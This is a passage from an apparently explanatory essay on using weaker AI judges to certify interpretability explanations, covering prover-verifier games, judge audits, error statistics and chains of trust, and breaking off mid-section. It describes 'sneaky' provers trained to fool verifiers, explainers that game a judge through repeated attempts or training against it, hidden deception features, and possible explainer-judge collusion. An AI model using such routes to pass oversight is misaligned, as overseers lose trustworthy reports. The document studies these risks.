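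Gauderis and colleagues think that representation cost and interpretation cost usually fall together, and they cite practical evidence that compressed models are often easier to interpret. They also propose measuring representation cost with a code that gives shorter lengths to structures people are likely to find interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks structures exactly as interpretation cost does, every compression is guaranteed to give a shorter explanation overall. Designing such a code requires knowing that ranking, but they say that researchers have studied interpretation cost much less than representation cost. If a laboratory estimated interpretation cost by asking a weaker model, the guarantee would hold for that model, and experiments would have to test how well it carries over to people.

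### Solutions written to convince a small model

In the most direct experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems so that a smaller model, the verifier, could check them. They then tested whether people could check the solutions too. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

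In each round of training, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds. The prover then played one of two roles. A "helpful" prover was rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The sneaky solutions were added to the next verifier's training data, so each new verifier was trained on more kinds of misleading solutions.

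The aim was a verifier that is both complete and sound. It is complete if the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and sound if it rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game is at equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. Real networks only approximate this ideal. After the first of the five rounds, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all the attacks tried on them, while those with a thousandth remained open to some attacks until the last round.

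For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began to work through each problem several times, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

By contrast, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the ones the model had written at the start, when it was imitating human mathematics, and far more of them were correct. Nobody had trained the prover on human judgements of legibility, so the improvement carried over from the small verifier to people.

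Contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part was a pilot with possible design flaws. If the finding holds, a small model is a better stand-in for people but a less useful safeguard for them, because a wrong explanation that the judge accepts may also fool the staff who audit it.

The size of the verifier also affected the results, though they were similar for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at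 all and that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. These results give some support for choosing a weaker judge for legibility as well as for cost and trust.

This experiment differs from certifying explanations in two ways. First, both models needed the known answers to the maths problems for training, but nobody has a list of correct labels for a strong model's features. Second, Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as being able to check whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the prover reached it, so a legible solution can be unfaithful. The experiment shows that people can follow arguments written for a small model, at least in school mathematics, but gives no evidence that those arguments describe what the prover did.

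### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, and researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report the original figures as 60% accuracy with the game and 80% without it. The drop was much larger in their own smaller version, which used a 7-billion-parameter prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was 57.0% after training for correctness alone and 22.3% after the standard game.

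Kim and Lee's remedy is to divide the work between two models. A solver works out an answer, and a translator must rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check without changing the final answer. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy stayed at 56.9%. Its solutions generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They also note that their standard prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the tax.

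A translator removes the loss of accuracy but makes faithfulness harder to establish. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the original, which is a much weaker requirement than accurately describing how the subject model works. Their translator could meet this requirement even if it replaced the solver's reasoning with a clean proof that the solver never used.

The same trade-off applies to explanation A. A judge or another model could translate its private word into "small print under an online listing", which people can read. But somebody must check that the phrase still fits the feature, because the original verdict was about the word. The laboratory can do this by rerunning the simulation test on the phrase.

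### Can a weaker model continue the reasoning?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how much of a stronger model's written reasoning a weaker model can use when no training has been done to make that reasoning legible. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. Two small models, with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, read the traces.

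The researchers cut off each trace at many points, gave a reader everything up to the cut and had it finish the problem. They used only traces that had led to the right answer. The main score, transfer utility, is the reader's average accuracy across all the cuts:

transfer utility = average over x of (reader's accuracy after the first x% of the trace)

Suppose a reader's accuracy is 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% after each quarter of a trace. The trace's transfer utility is the average, 60%. If the accuracy instead stays at 20% until the last quarter and then jumps to 90%, the transfer utility is 37.5%. Traces therefore score better when they set out useful steps along the way than when they skip steps the reader needs.

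More accurate models tended to write less usable traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve at 81%, came eleventh on transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B, at 58%, came second. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the three most accurate models and came first. Reward models, which score answers during training, gave scores almost unrelated to transfer utility, so ordinary training does not seem to push models towards legibility.

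The weak readers largely agreed with one another. Rankings of the twelve models based on the two readers had an average correlation of 0.90, and a third reader with 7 billion parameters gave similar results. This suggests that language models share enough background for one to stand in for another. However, Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers and say that legibility for people could differ.

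Their data give a specific reason to expect a difference. Longer traces had higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B all ranked in the top four, and their traces were very repetitive and averaged between 3,783 and 4,767 tokens. Even 3,783 tokens is roughly 2,800 words, or about twelve minutes' reading. Repetition does little harm to a small model and gives it more chances to pick up the method. But Roytburg and colleagues cite research showing that wordy material increases people's mental load, and Kirchner's contractors struggled as solutions became longer. A judge that preferred the traces it could use best might therefore choose the ones people find most tiring.

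#### Where legible reasoning helps a checker

Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models check whether whole traces were correct, which is closer to a judge's work. In one experiment, a larger model planted an error in some of the traces. In mathematics, transfer utility correlated strongly with precision, the share of traces flagged as wrong that really were wrong (a correlation of 0.90 for the 3.8-billion-parameter checker). That checker also missed fewer errors in traces from models with high transfer utility.

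In the logic puzzles, the checker raised fewer false alarms when the reasoning was more legible, but it didn't catch more of the errors. In the science questions, legibility gave no reliable advantage once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that the checkers lacked the necessary facts. A reader can redo a step of arithmetic from what is on the page, but someone who doesn't know the chemistry can't check a claim about a reaction, even if it is clearly written.

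The source of the errors also mattered. On GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics, the checker scored 0.83 on planted errors but 0.47 on the model's own errors, using a measure that combines precision with the share of errors caught. The model's own errors were probably harder to spot, because they came from problems that most of the twelve models had failed, but they are also the kind a judge would meet in use. A laboratory that tests its judge only on planted errors could greatly overestimate how well it finds errors in use.

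### Chess concepts that a network could learn

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to using a weaker model to decide which ideas people should learn. It studies AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched the program's activations for directions that represented chess concepts, looking for concepts that were new to people and that people could learn. Asking grandmasters to try every candidate would have taken far too long, so the researchers tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn them.

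The student practised on positions that illustrated each candidate concept, and the researchers discarded any concept the student didn't learn to apply. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Another filter, for novelty, removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four grandmasters then studied positions built around concepts that had passed, along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four improved at solving such positions. AlphaZero had never learned from human games, so nothing in its training pushed its concepts towards human ones, but people could still learn some of them. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so many of their concepts should be closer to human ones.

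The study is better evidence that people can be taught such concepts than that the filter works. The grandmasters saw only concepts that the student had learned, so nobody knows whether they would have failed to learn the other 97.6%. Some of those may have been easy for a person but hard for that network. The four grandmasters were also unusual readers, because world-class players already have names for thousands of patterns that a new concept can build on. In terms of description length, their background theory B was very large, and a club player might have needed a much longer lesson.

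The grandmasters also learned from examples, without a verbal definition. A laboratory could try to teach its staff a judge's private concepts the same way. If no short phrase captures explanation A, the staff could study passages where the feature is active and passages where it is inactive until they can sort new ones. They could then use the concept without having a word for it.

### When a weaker model can stand in for a person

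The evidence supports using a weaker model in place of a human reader when both can check each step from what they are shown. School mathematics meets this condition, and labels about punctuation, grammar or place names probably do too, because the judge and the staff already share the vocabulary. Most of the laboratory's 10,000 labels may be of this kind. The judge should be clearly weaker than the explainer but able to do the task, since Kirchner and colleagues found that legibility suffered when the gap between the two was too small or too large.

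The weaker model is a poor stand-in for the staff when checking an explanation depends on knowledge that only one of them has. A small model may recognise an obscure programming library that the staff have never heard of, while the staff may rely on laboratory procedures that aren't in the model's training data. The model is also a poor stand-in when an explanation is long, because it doesn't get tired and people do. The same is true when the label that best predicts activations doesn't tell the staff whether to attach an alarm.

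Training an explainer against the judge makes it harder to trust that explanations simple for the judge are also simple for people. Kirchner's prover stayed close to ordinary mathematical English, partly because the training penalised large departures from its original style. Without such a limit, an explainer could drift into a private code like the one Dingeto found, which would be simple for the judge but misleading to people.

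A laboratory can narrow the gap by giving the judge some of a person's limits. It can cap labels at ten common words, show the judge no more text than a person could read in a minute, and repeat the test with a judge from a different model family to catch words that only one family uses in a particular sense. These measures address length and model-specific meanings, but they can't reveal a concept that all language models share and people lack, because a label for it would be simple for every model. Only people can find such labels, by trying to use them.

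## How much human checking can a weaker judge replace?

If a judge makes some mistakes that only people can find, the laboratory has to decide how many labels its staff must still read. A judge can save them far more work by separating true labels from false ones than by helping to estimate how many false ones remain.

Take the 10,000 labels again, but suppose the laboratory now has a much better explainer and a slightly better judge. Only 2% of the labels are false. The judge rejects 90% of the false labels and 5% of the true ones:

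| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| False labels | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All labels | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

The judge has cut the share of false labels from 2% to 0.21%, but only 180 of its 670 rejections, or 27%, are correct. True labels outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more wrong rejections than correct ones. If the staff discard everything the judge rejects, they lose 490 true labels. If they read the rejected labels instead, at five minutes each, they need 56 hours, compared with 833 hours to read all 10,000.

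### Working back from the verdicts to the true error rate

In practice the staff don't have this table. They see only that the judge rejected 6.7% of the labels. They can still work out how many are false if they know the judge's two error rates. Let θ be the share of labels that are false, t the share of false labels that the judge rejects, and f the share of true labels that it rejects. The overall rejection rate R is then:

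R = tθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (R − f) / (t − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

But the staff have to estimate t and f from an audit sample, and a small error in f changes θ more than a much larger error in t. A random sample of 500 labels would contain about 10 false ones and 490 true ones. Suppose the judge rejects 9 of the 10 and 25 of the 490. The estimate of f is then about 5%, with an uncertainty of about one percentage point. If f is 4%, the formula gives a θ of 3.1%, and if f is 6%, it gives 0.8%. Lowering t from 90% to 80% only raises θ to 2.3%.

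In this example, the corrected estimate is less precise than one made without the judge. Its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the staff count the false labels in their audit sample.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the human and machine verdicts together. Their method searches for the values of θ, t and f that make all the observed verdicts most probable. It maximises this sum:

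9 log(θt) + 1 log(θ(1 − t)) + 25 log((1 − θ)f) + 465 log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + 636 log R + 8,864 log(1 − R)

The first four numbers come from the audit sample, where the judge rejected 9 false labels and accepted 1, and rejected 25 true labels and accepted 465. The last two are the judge's rejections and acceptances among the 9,500 labels that no human read.

The search only considers values of t and f within ranges that each have a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the audit sample. Here t can lie between 71% and 94%, and f between 4.1% and 6.5%. These limits keep the estimate from reaching absurd values when there are few human labels, but a range that misses the true value biases the result. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version, in which the user fixes t and f in advance, and show that a small error in t causes only θ/(1 − θ) times as much bias as the same error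 in f. With 2% of labels false, that is one forty-ninth, so the staff should take most care in estimating f, the judge's false-alarm rate.

The gains are modest. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, Shen and colleagues reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with rival methods. When they grouped the items by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group, the reduction reached about 30%. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of human labels, so these reductions are roughly equivalent to needing 9% and 30% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

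### When an audit finds no errors

The staff will rely on the 9,330 accepted labels, so the error rate among those matters most to them. The judge gave all of these labels the same verdict, so its verdicts can't help estimate that rate, and someone has to read a random sample of the labels instead.

Suppose they read n accepted labels and find none false. If a share p of the accepted labels were false, the chance of this would be:

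(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n, which is the *rule of three*. They can support a limit of 1% by reading 300 labels without finding an error, but a limit of 0.2% requires 1,500.

Those 1,500 checks would take 125 hours. If the staff also read the 670 rejected labels, they read 2,170 in all, and the judge replaces about 78% of the human checking. The judge replaces a larger share in larger batches, because the number of checks required by the rule of three depends on the error rate to be ruled out and hardly at all on the number of labels. Auditing the accepted labels in a batch of a million would still take only 1,500 checks. But an error rate of 0.2% in a million labels means 2,000 false ones. A laboratory that could tolerate only 20 would need 150,000 checks without an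 error.

An audit is also unlikely to find no false labels unless the judge is better than the limit requires. In the example, 0.21% of the accepted labels are false, so 1,500 checks would find about three false labels on average and would find none only 4% of the time. If the staff found three, they could claim only that the error rate is below about 0.5%.

The limit is also an average over all accepted labels, and the error rate may be higher among the labels the laboratory worries about. Suppose 300 of the accepted labels concern lying or concealment. A random sample of 1,500 would include about 48 of them, and 48 checks without an error can't support a limit below 6% for that group. The staff should read all 300, which takes 25 hours, though this won't catch deception features that were given harmless labels.

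### Why the judge adds little to the measurement

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied the common practice of having one model grade another's answers and using a few human grades to correct the judge's bias. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, they proved that a better statistical method often can't let the staff read far fewer labels.

The standard correction starts from the judge's rejection rate on the unread labels and adjusts it by the difference between people and judge on the audit sample. In the example, the judge rejected 6.7% of the unread labels. On the audit sample, people found 2.0% false and the judge rejected 6.8%. The corrected estimate is:

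6.7% + (2.0% − 6.8%) = 1.9%

This corrected estimate is right on average but noisy, because the judge and the staff disagree on 5.1% of labels when only 2% are false. The best method is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human count. In this case, the corrected estimate should get only about a quarter of the weight.

#### The theorem and its proof

Dorner and colleagues' theorem applies when people and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts, the human sample is random, and the method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average. Let b be the share of the evaluated model's answers that are correct, and let the agreement be the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the human one. If

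0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b

then no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

The proof begins with the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. Dorner and colleagues use it to show that nothing beats the best weighted average. The most it can save depends only on the correlation ρ between the human and machine verdicts:

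largest possible saving in human labels = ρ²

They then work through the extreme cases to find the highest value that ρ² can take under the theorem's condition. The limit is ½, which comes from a judge that catches every false answer and makes as many mistakes as the evaluated model, when both make very few.

For example, suppose the judge makes 200 mistakes on the 10,000 labels, as many as the explainer, and all of them are false alarms. It rejects all 200 false labels, but also 200 true ones, so only half of its rejections are correct and ρ² is 0.49.

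The laboratory's own judge does worse. It agrees with people on 94.9% of labels, and 98% of the labels are true, so the condition holds. Its ρ² is 0.23, so the staff could skip at most 23% of their human checks. With the judge's help, 387 human checks would measure the share of false labels as precisely as 500 would without it.

The judge described at the start would have saved up to 62% of the human checking, although it caught slightly fewer of the wrong labels. It agreed with people on 93% of labels, while the explainer got only 80% right, so the theorem's condition didn't hold. As explainers improve, judges of the same quality therefore become less useful for measuring how often explainers are wrong.

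#### Tests on real models

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in human checking for pairs of real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge answered each question itself and marked the other model right if their answers matched. The saving exceeded half only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the saving with GPT-4 as judge sometimes came close to half but never reached it. In many cases, especially on MMLU, the saving was far smaller.

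Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, it still saved less than half of the human checking for Claude 3.5, a stronger model, and slightly more than half for the weaker Llama 3 70B. Treating each of the 57 MMLU subjects separately didn't change much either. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, it saved no more than half in any subject.

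#### From answers to explanations

The theorem applies directly to labels, with the explainer replacing the evaluated model. The limit holds when the judge makes more mistakes about labels than the explainer makes in writing them, so a judge can be weaker than the *subject* model without being subject to the limit.

Dorner and colleagues assume that judging a task is about as hard as doing it, and they suggest that the limit could be avoided on tasks that are much easier to judge. Labeling features may be such a task, because the explainer has to come up with a phrase, while the judge only has to compare it with some snippets. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the explainer, a more general version of the theorem allows the judge to replace up to three quarters of the human checking. There is less reason to expect claims about a subject model's motives to be easy to judge.

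The theorem limits only how much the judge helps to measure errors, so the judge could still remove 180 of the 200 false labels.

However, the number of labels the judge passes is not a reliable way to compare explainers. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can rank models better than itself in reverse order. This can happen on yes-or-no questions if every model answers correctly whenever the judge does. Each extra question a model gets right is then one the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks that answer wrong. For a judge with 94.9% agreement, only a gap of more than 10.2 percentage points between two explainers would guarantee the right order.

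### Do judges agree with people about explanations?

So far, the human verdict has counted as the truth. But people may disagree with each other about explanations, and the usual measure of agreement can make a useless judge look good. A judge that rejected 2% of labels at random would agree with people about 96% of the time, which is more often than the laboratory's judge does, even though the laboratory's judge catches 90% of the false labels.

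Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a scale with several steps, a weighted kappa counts a near miss as less serious than a complete disagreement. The random judge scores 0. The laboratory's judge scores only about 0.40, even though it catches nine false labels in ten, because kappa falls when false labels are rare. The staff can't infer a judge's error rates from its kappa, so they should measure those rates separately.

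*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on explanations of a model's internals. The researchers had AI agents describe components of 84 small models with known circuits, so each of the 163 components had a correct description. In one model, for example, one component detects the letter "x" and another computes the fraction of letters so far that were "x". GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the agents' descriptions were correct, partly correct or wrong. Two graduate students also judged 110 of the descriptions in the same way.

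The weighted kappa between the judges and the students was 0.75, almost as high as the 0.80 between the two students. But the judges could compare each description with the correct answer, which a certifier doesn't have.

The same people and models also rated whether each agent's planned experiment would really test its hypothesis. This task is closer to a certifier's work because the rater has to decide what would count as evidence. Kappa was only 0.48 between judges and students, and 0.46 between the students. In a second set of ratings, agreement between one judge and one student ranged from 0.23 to 0.59. Khan and colleagues decided not to use these ratings as an official measure in their benchmark.

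The students gave the judge no consistent standard to match, so a better judge would not solve this problem. The laboratory would first have to write clearer criteria and check that its staff apply them the same way.

Human mistakes also limit what an audit can show. If the staff wrongly fail 1% of true labels, an audit of 1,500 accepted labels will report about 15 true labels as errors, along with about three real errors. A second reader can catch these false alarms with little extra work by checking every reported error. False labels that the staff pass are harder to deal with. If the staff miss one in five, the rule of three becomes 3/(0.8n), and supporting a limit of 0.2% takes 1,875 checks that find no errors.

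#### Judges that agree only with each other

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result for models' explanations of their own answers. The study examined whether quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its numbers less precisely, makes these explanations worse. In a user study, 48 people rated explanations for trustworthiness and coherence. Several models then rated the same explanations.

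The judges mostly agreed with each other, but their agreement with people was weak or negative, and never statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences in quality were too subtle, and that the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length.

The study shows that agreement between judges is poor evidence that people would agree with them, so a laboratory can't replace its human audit by adding another judge and checking that the verdicts match. It doesn't show that models are bad at recognising faithful explanations, because nobody asked the raters about faithfulness.

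Together, the two studies support using judges to compare explanations with a known answer. They give little support for using judges to detect fine differences in quality or to answer questions that people answer inconsistently.

### How long an audited judge stays reliable

An audit measures how well a judge evaluates one explainer's labels for one subject model. When the laboratory trains a new subject model, it may want to keep using the judge without repeating the audit.

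*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to judges as the models they assess improve. The researchers trained judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult maths problem, using solutions from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. They then tested the judges on solutions from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

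The judges were less accurate on the newer models' solutions in all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods, including those with the larger base model. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Part of the problem was that the judges' training was out of date. Judges trained on the newer models' solutions did better on those solutions than the old judges in every case, by up to 7.6 points. They also remained usable on the older models' solutions, with accuracy between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old judges'. The laboratory could also train its existing judge further instead of starting again. In the three cases that Singh and colleagues tried, further training reduced the gap between new and old solutions from 5.5 points to 2.9, from 3.2 to 0.8, and from 1.6 to 0.4.

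New questions reduced judges' accuracy even more than new models did. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on problems they hadn't seen in training than on new solutions to familiar ones. This is worrying for judges of explanations, because a new subject model has new features as well as new labels.

The size of the effect may differ for explanations, since these judges always chose between two solutions, exactly one of which was right. But even a small drop would matter to the laboratory. If its judge caught 84% of false labels instead of 90%, the accepted labels would include 32 false ones instead of 20. A change in the false-alarm rate would distort the estimate of how many labels are false. If that rate rose from 5% to 8% and the staff kept using the old figure, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give an estimate of 5.5% when the true share was still 2%.

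The laboratory therefore needs an audit for each new subject model, and another whenever it retrains the judge. Retraining also weakens the case for trusting the judge. With four new models a year, audits of 1,500 labels each would take 500 hours a year, which is still less than it would take to read one batch of 10,000 labels.

### Repeated attempts defeat the audit

Even a recent audit can badly underestimate how many false labels get through if the explainer may try again after a rejection. Suppose the laboratory has a stricter judge that passes only 5% of false labels. If the explainer submits several false labels for the same feature, and the judge's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

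1 − 0.95ᵏ

Here k is the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Chance that a false label passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Suppose 1,000 features have no true label because they are active on unrelated pieces of text. If the explainer gets one attempt per feature, the judge certifies about 50 false labels. If it gets up to 20 attempts per feature, the judge certifies about 640. Each verdict is still as reliable as the audit found, but the audit measured how often the judge passes a first attempt, and the laboratory uses whichever attempt passes.

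The same thing happens if the explainer writes 20 candidates at once and the laboratory keeps the one with the highest score. Training an explainer to get high scores from the judge is a more extreme case, with thousands of attempts and a reward for every success.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the explainer only rewords the same false claim, the judge may reject every version, and the chance that one passes stays much lower than 64%. If the explainer learns from each rejection what the judge tends to miss, the chance could be much higher.

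Making the judge strict enough to withstand 20 attempts isn't practical. To keep the total chance of a false label passing at 5%, the judge could pass only 0.26% of false labels on each attempt. By the rule of three, the staff would need to see it reject about 1,170 false labels without passing one. Since only 2% of the labels are false, they would have to read more than 58,000 labels to find that many. Planting false labels would be quicker, but planted errors were much easier for Roytburg and colleagues' checker to catch than a model's own errors.

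It takes less work to limit the number of attempts and draw the audit sample from the labels that the laboratory finally accepts. An audit at that stage also counts false labels that passed on a later attempt. The staff could test each new attempt on fresh snippets, too, so that a label can't pass just because it fits the old ones.

The laboratory must then accept the result of its audit, because it could also repeat an audit until it passed. If 0.2% of the accepted labels are false, a sample of 1,500 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. A laboratory that adjusted its explainer and audited again after each failure would have a 64% chance of a clean audit within 20 attempts, even if the adjustments didn't improve the labels.

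## What happens to trust and simplicity over several links?

So far, there has been a single judge between the explainer and the staff. A laboratory might use several, to catch more false labels or to handle subject models that its weakest judge can't. A link is any point where one party vouches for another, and links can form a relay or a ladder.

In a relay, several judges assess explanations of the same subject model, and each passes its verdict to the next. A small, cheap model might screen the laboratory's 10,000 labels, a larger one might review those that passed, and another might summarise the results for the staff. In a ladder, a certified model becomes a judge. A weak model, A, certifies explanations of a stronger model, B. If those explanations convince the staff that B isn't working against them, B then judges explanations of C, which is stronger still.

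A relay that passes a false label adds one error to the laboratory's labels, but if A wrongly clears B in a ladder, all of B's verdicts about C are suspect, and so is everything C later certifies. Laboratories might accept that risk because a ladder could extend trust to models capable of scheming.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the idea in 2014 and called it bootstrapping. A weak overseer that thinks for a long time can supervise an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then supervise a slightly smarter one, and so on until the technology, not the overseer, sets the limit. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) later proposed iterated amplification, a training method that builds up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

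Christiano's original version kept a person in every link. The person could consult the agent while rating its proposed actions, so the final rating was always one that a person would give with help. In a ladder of judges, B's verdict on C counts only because A accepted explanations of B, and people may have read only a sample of those explanations.

### Failures along a ladder

Suppose a ladder has five links and each holds with probability 0.95. If the links fail independently:

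P(all five hold) = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

With twenty links, the probability falls to 0.36. Independence is a strong assumption, but there is a bound that doesn't need it. The chance that at least one link fails can't exceed the sum of the separate failure rates:

P(at least one fails) ≤ 5 × 0.05 = 0.25

All five links therefore hold with a probability of at least 0.75, no matter how their failures depend on each other. The probability is exactly 0.75 if no two links fail together, and 0.95 if all five always fail together. For a short ladder, independence is close to the worst case. With twenty links, the failure probabilities sum to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

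The figure of 0.77 can also be exact without independence, if each 0.95 is the probability that a link holds *given* that all the earlier ones held. Staff will probably estimate the links this way, taking it for granted that A was right about B when they assess whether B is fit to judge C.

The 0.95 is much harder to justify. An audit sample can show how often a judge errs on labels, but nobody can draw a sample of 500 models like B and count the deceptive ones. Each link also depends on three conditions: A's verdicts must be sound, the explanations must cover whatever would reveal deception in B, and B must be good enough to judge C. If each condition holds with probability 0.95 given the others, the link holds with probability 0.86, and five such links all hold with probability 0.46.

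### Second opinions from similar judges

In a relay, an extra judge can make the result safer. If both judges examine the evidence and a label must satisfy both, a false label gets through only when both miss it. Let m be the share of false labels that each judge misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

For judges that each miss 10% of false labels, and a batch that contains 200 of them:

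| Correlation between misses | Both miss | False labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second judge catches fewer than half of the 20 false labels that the first one missed. Using both judges also means rejecting more true labels. If each judge independently rejects 5% of them, the pair rejects almost 10%.

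Shared failures do more harm in a relay than in a ladder. A ladder works only if every link holds, so it is more reliable when failures coincide. A second opinion is useful only when the judges fail on different labels. Anthropic researchers have described a plan to catch misalignment with many "largely-independent" lines of defence, and its value depends on how independent they actually are.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models that had answered the same multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and in a set of 349 models, those with the same architecture did too. More accurate models also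 shared more errors, even when they had no obvious connection. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader received inflated scores, especially related ones, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in judges that graded free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

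Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among judges directly. They made ten judges by giving five small open models two different prompts each, and asked them which of two answers was better. The errors had an average correlation of 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

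Even a unanimous vote of the ten therefore carried about as much information as 3.5 independent votes. Three much stronger judges from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Strong judges from different developers were about as correlated as those from the same developer.

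In pairs of one strong and one small open judge, the two judges' errors had an average correlation of only 0.07. This is encouraging for delegated certification because it suggests that a weak judge wouldn't repeat most of a strong explainer's mistakes. But the small judges were also wrong more often, on about 34% of the pairs of answers, compared with about 11% for the strong ones. At those rates, a correlation of 0.07 means that a small judge would be wrong on about 43% of the pairs that a strong judge got wrong. It would catch a little over half of those errors, but it would also raise many false alarms.

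A low correlation can also be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that judges with a particular bias were often wrong together. The majority's verdicts became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent.

A different type of judge might not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, the fixed-answer model that Chen used to score feature labels. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and using the two in sequence brought only small gains. An explainer and its scorer could also collude, and then a second verdict would add no protection.

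None of these studies asked judges about explanations of a model's internals. Labels checked against recorded activations may produce fewer shared errors than general questions, because the judge can rely on evidence instead of what it learned in training. Labels that sound right to every model, such as the one about fictional villains, probably produce more.

### Relays that pass on the verdict without the evidence

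A second judge may see only the first one's report, since a report takes less work to read than dozens of snippets. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested how well models pass on information this way. Each test began with a brief containing twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task. A model rewrote the brief, the next model rewrote that version, and so on through six rewrites.

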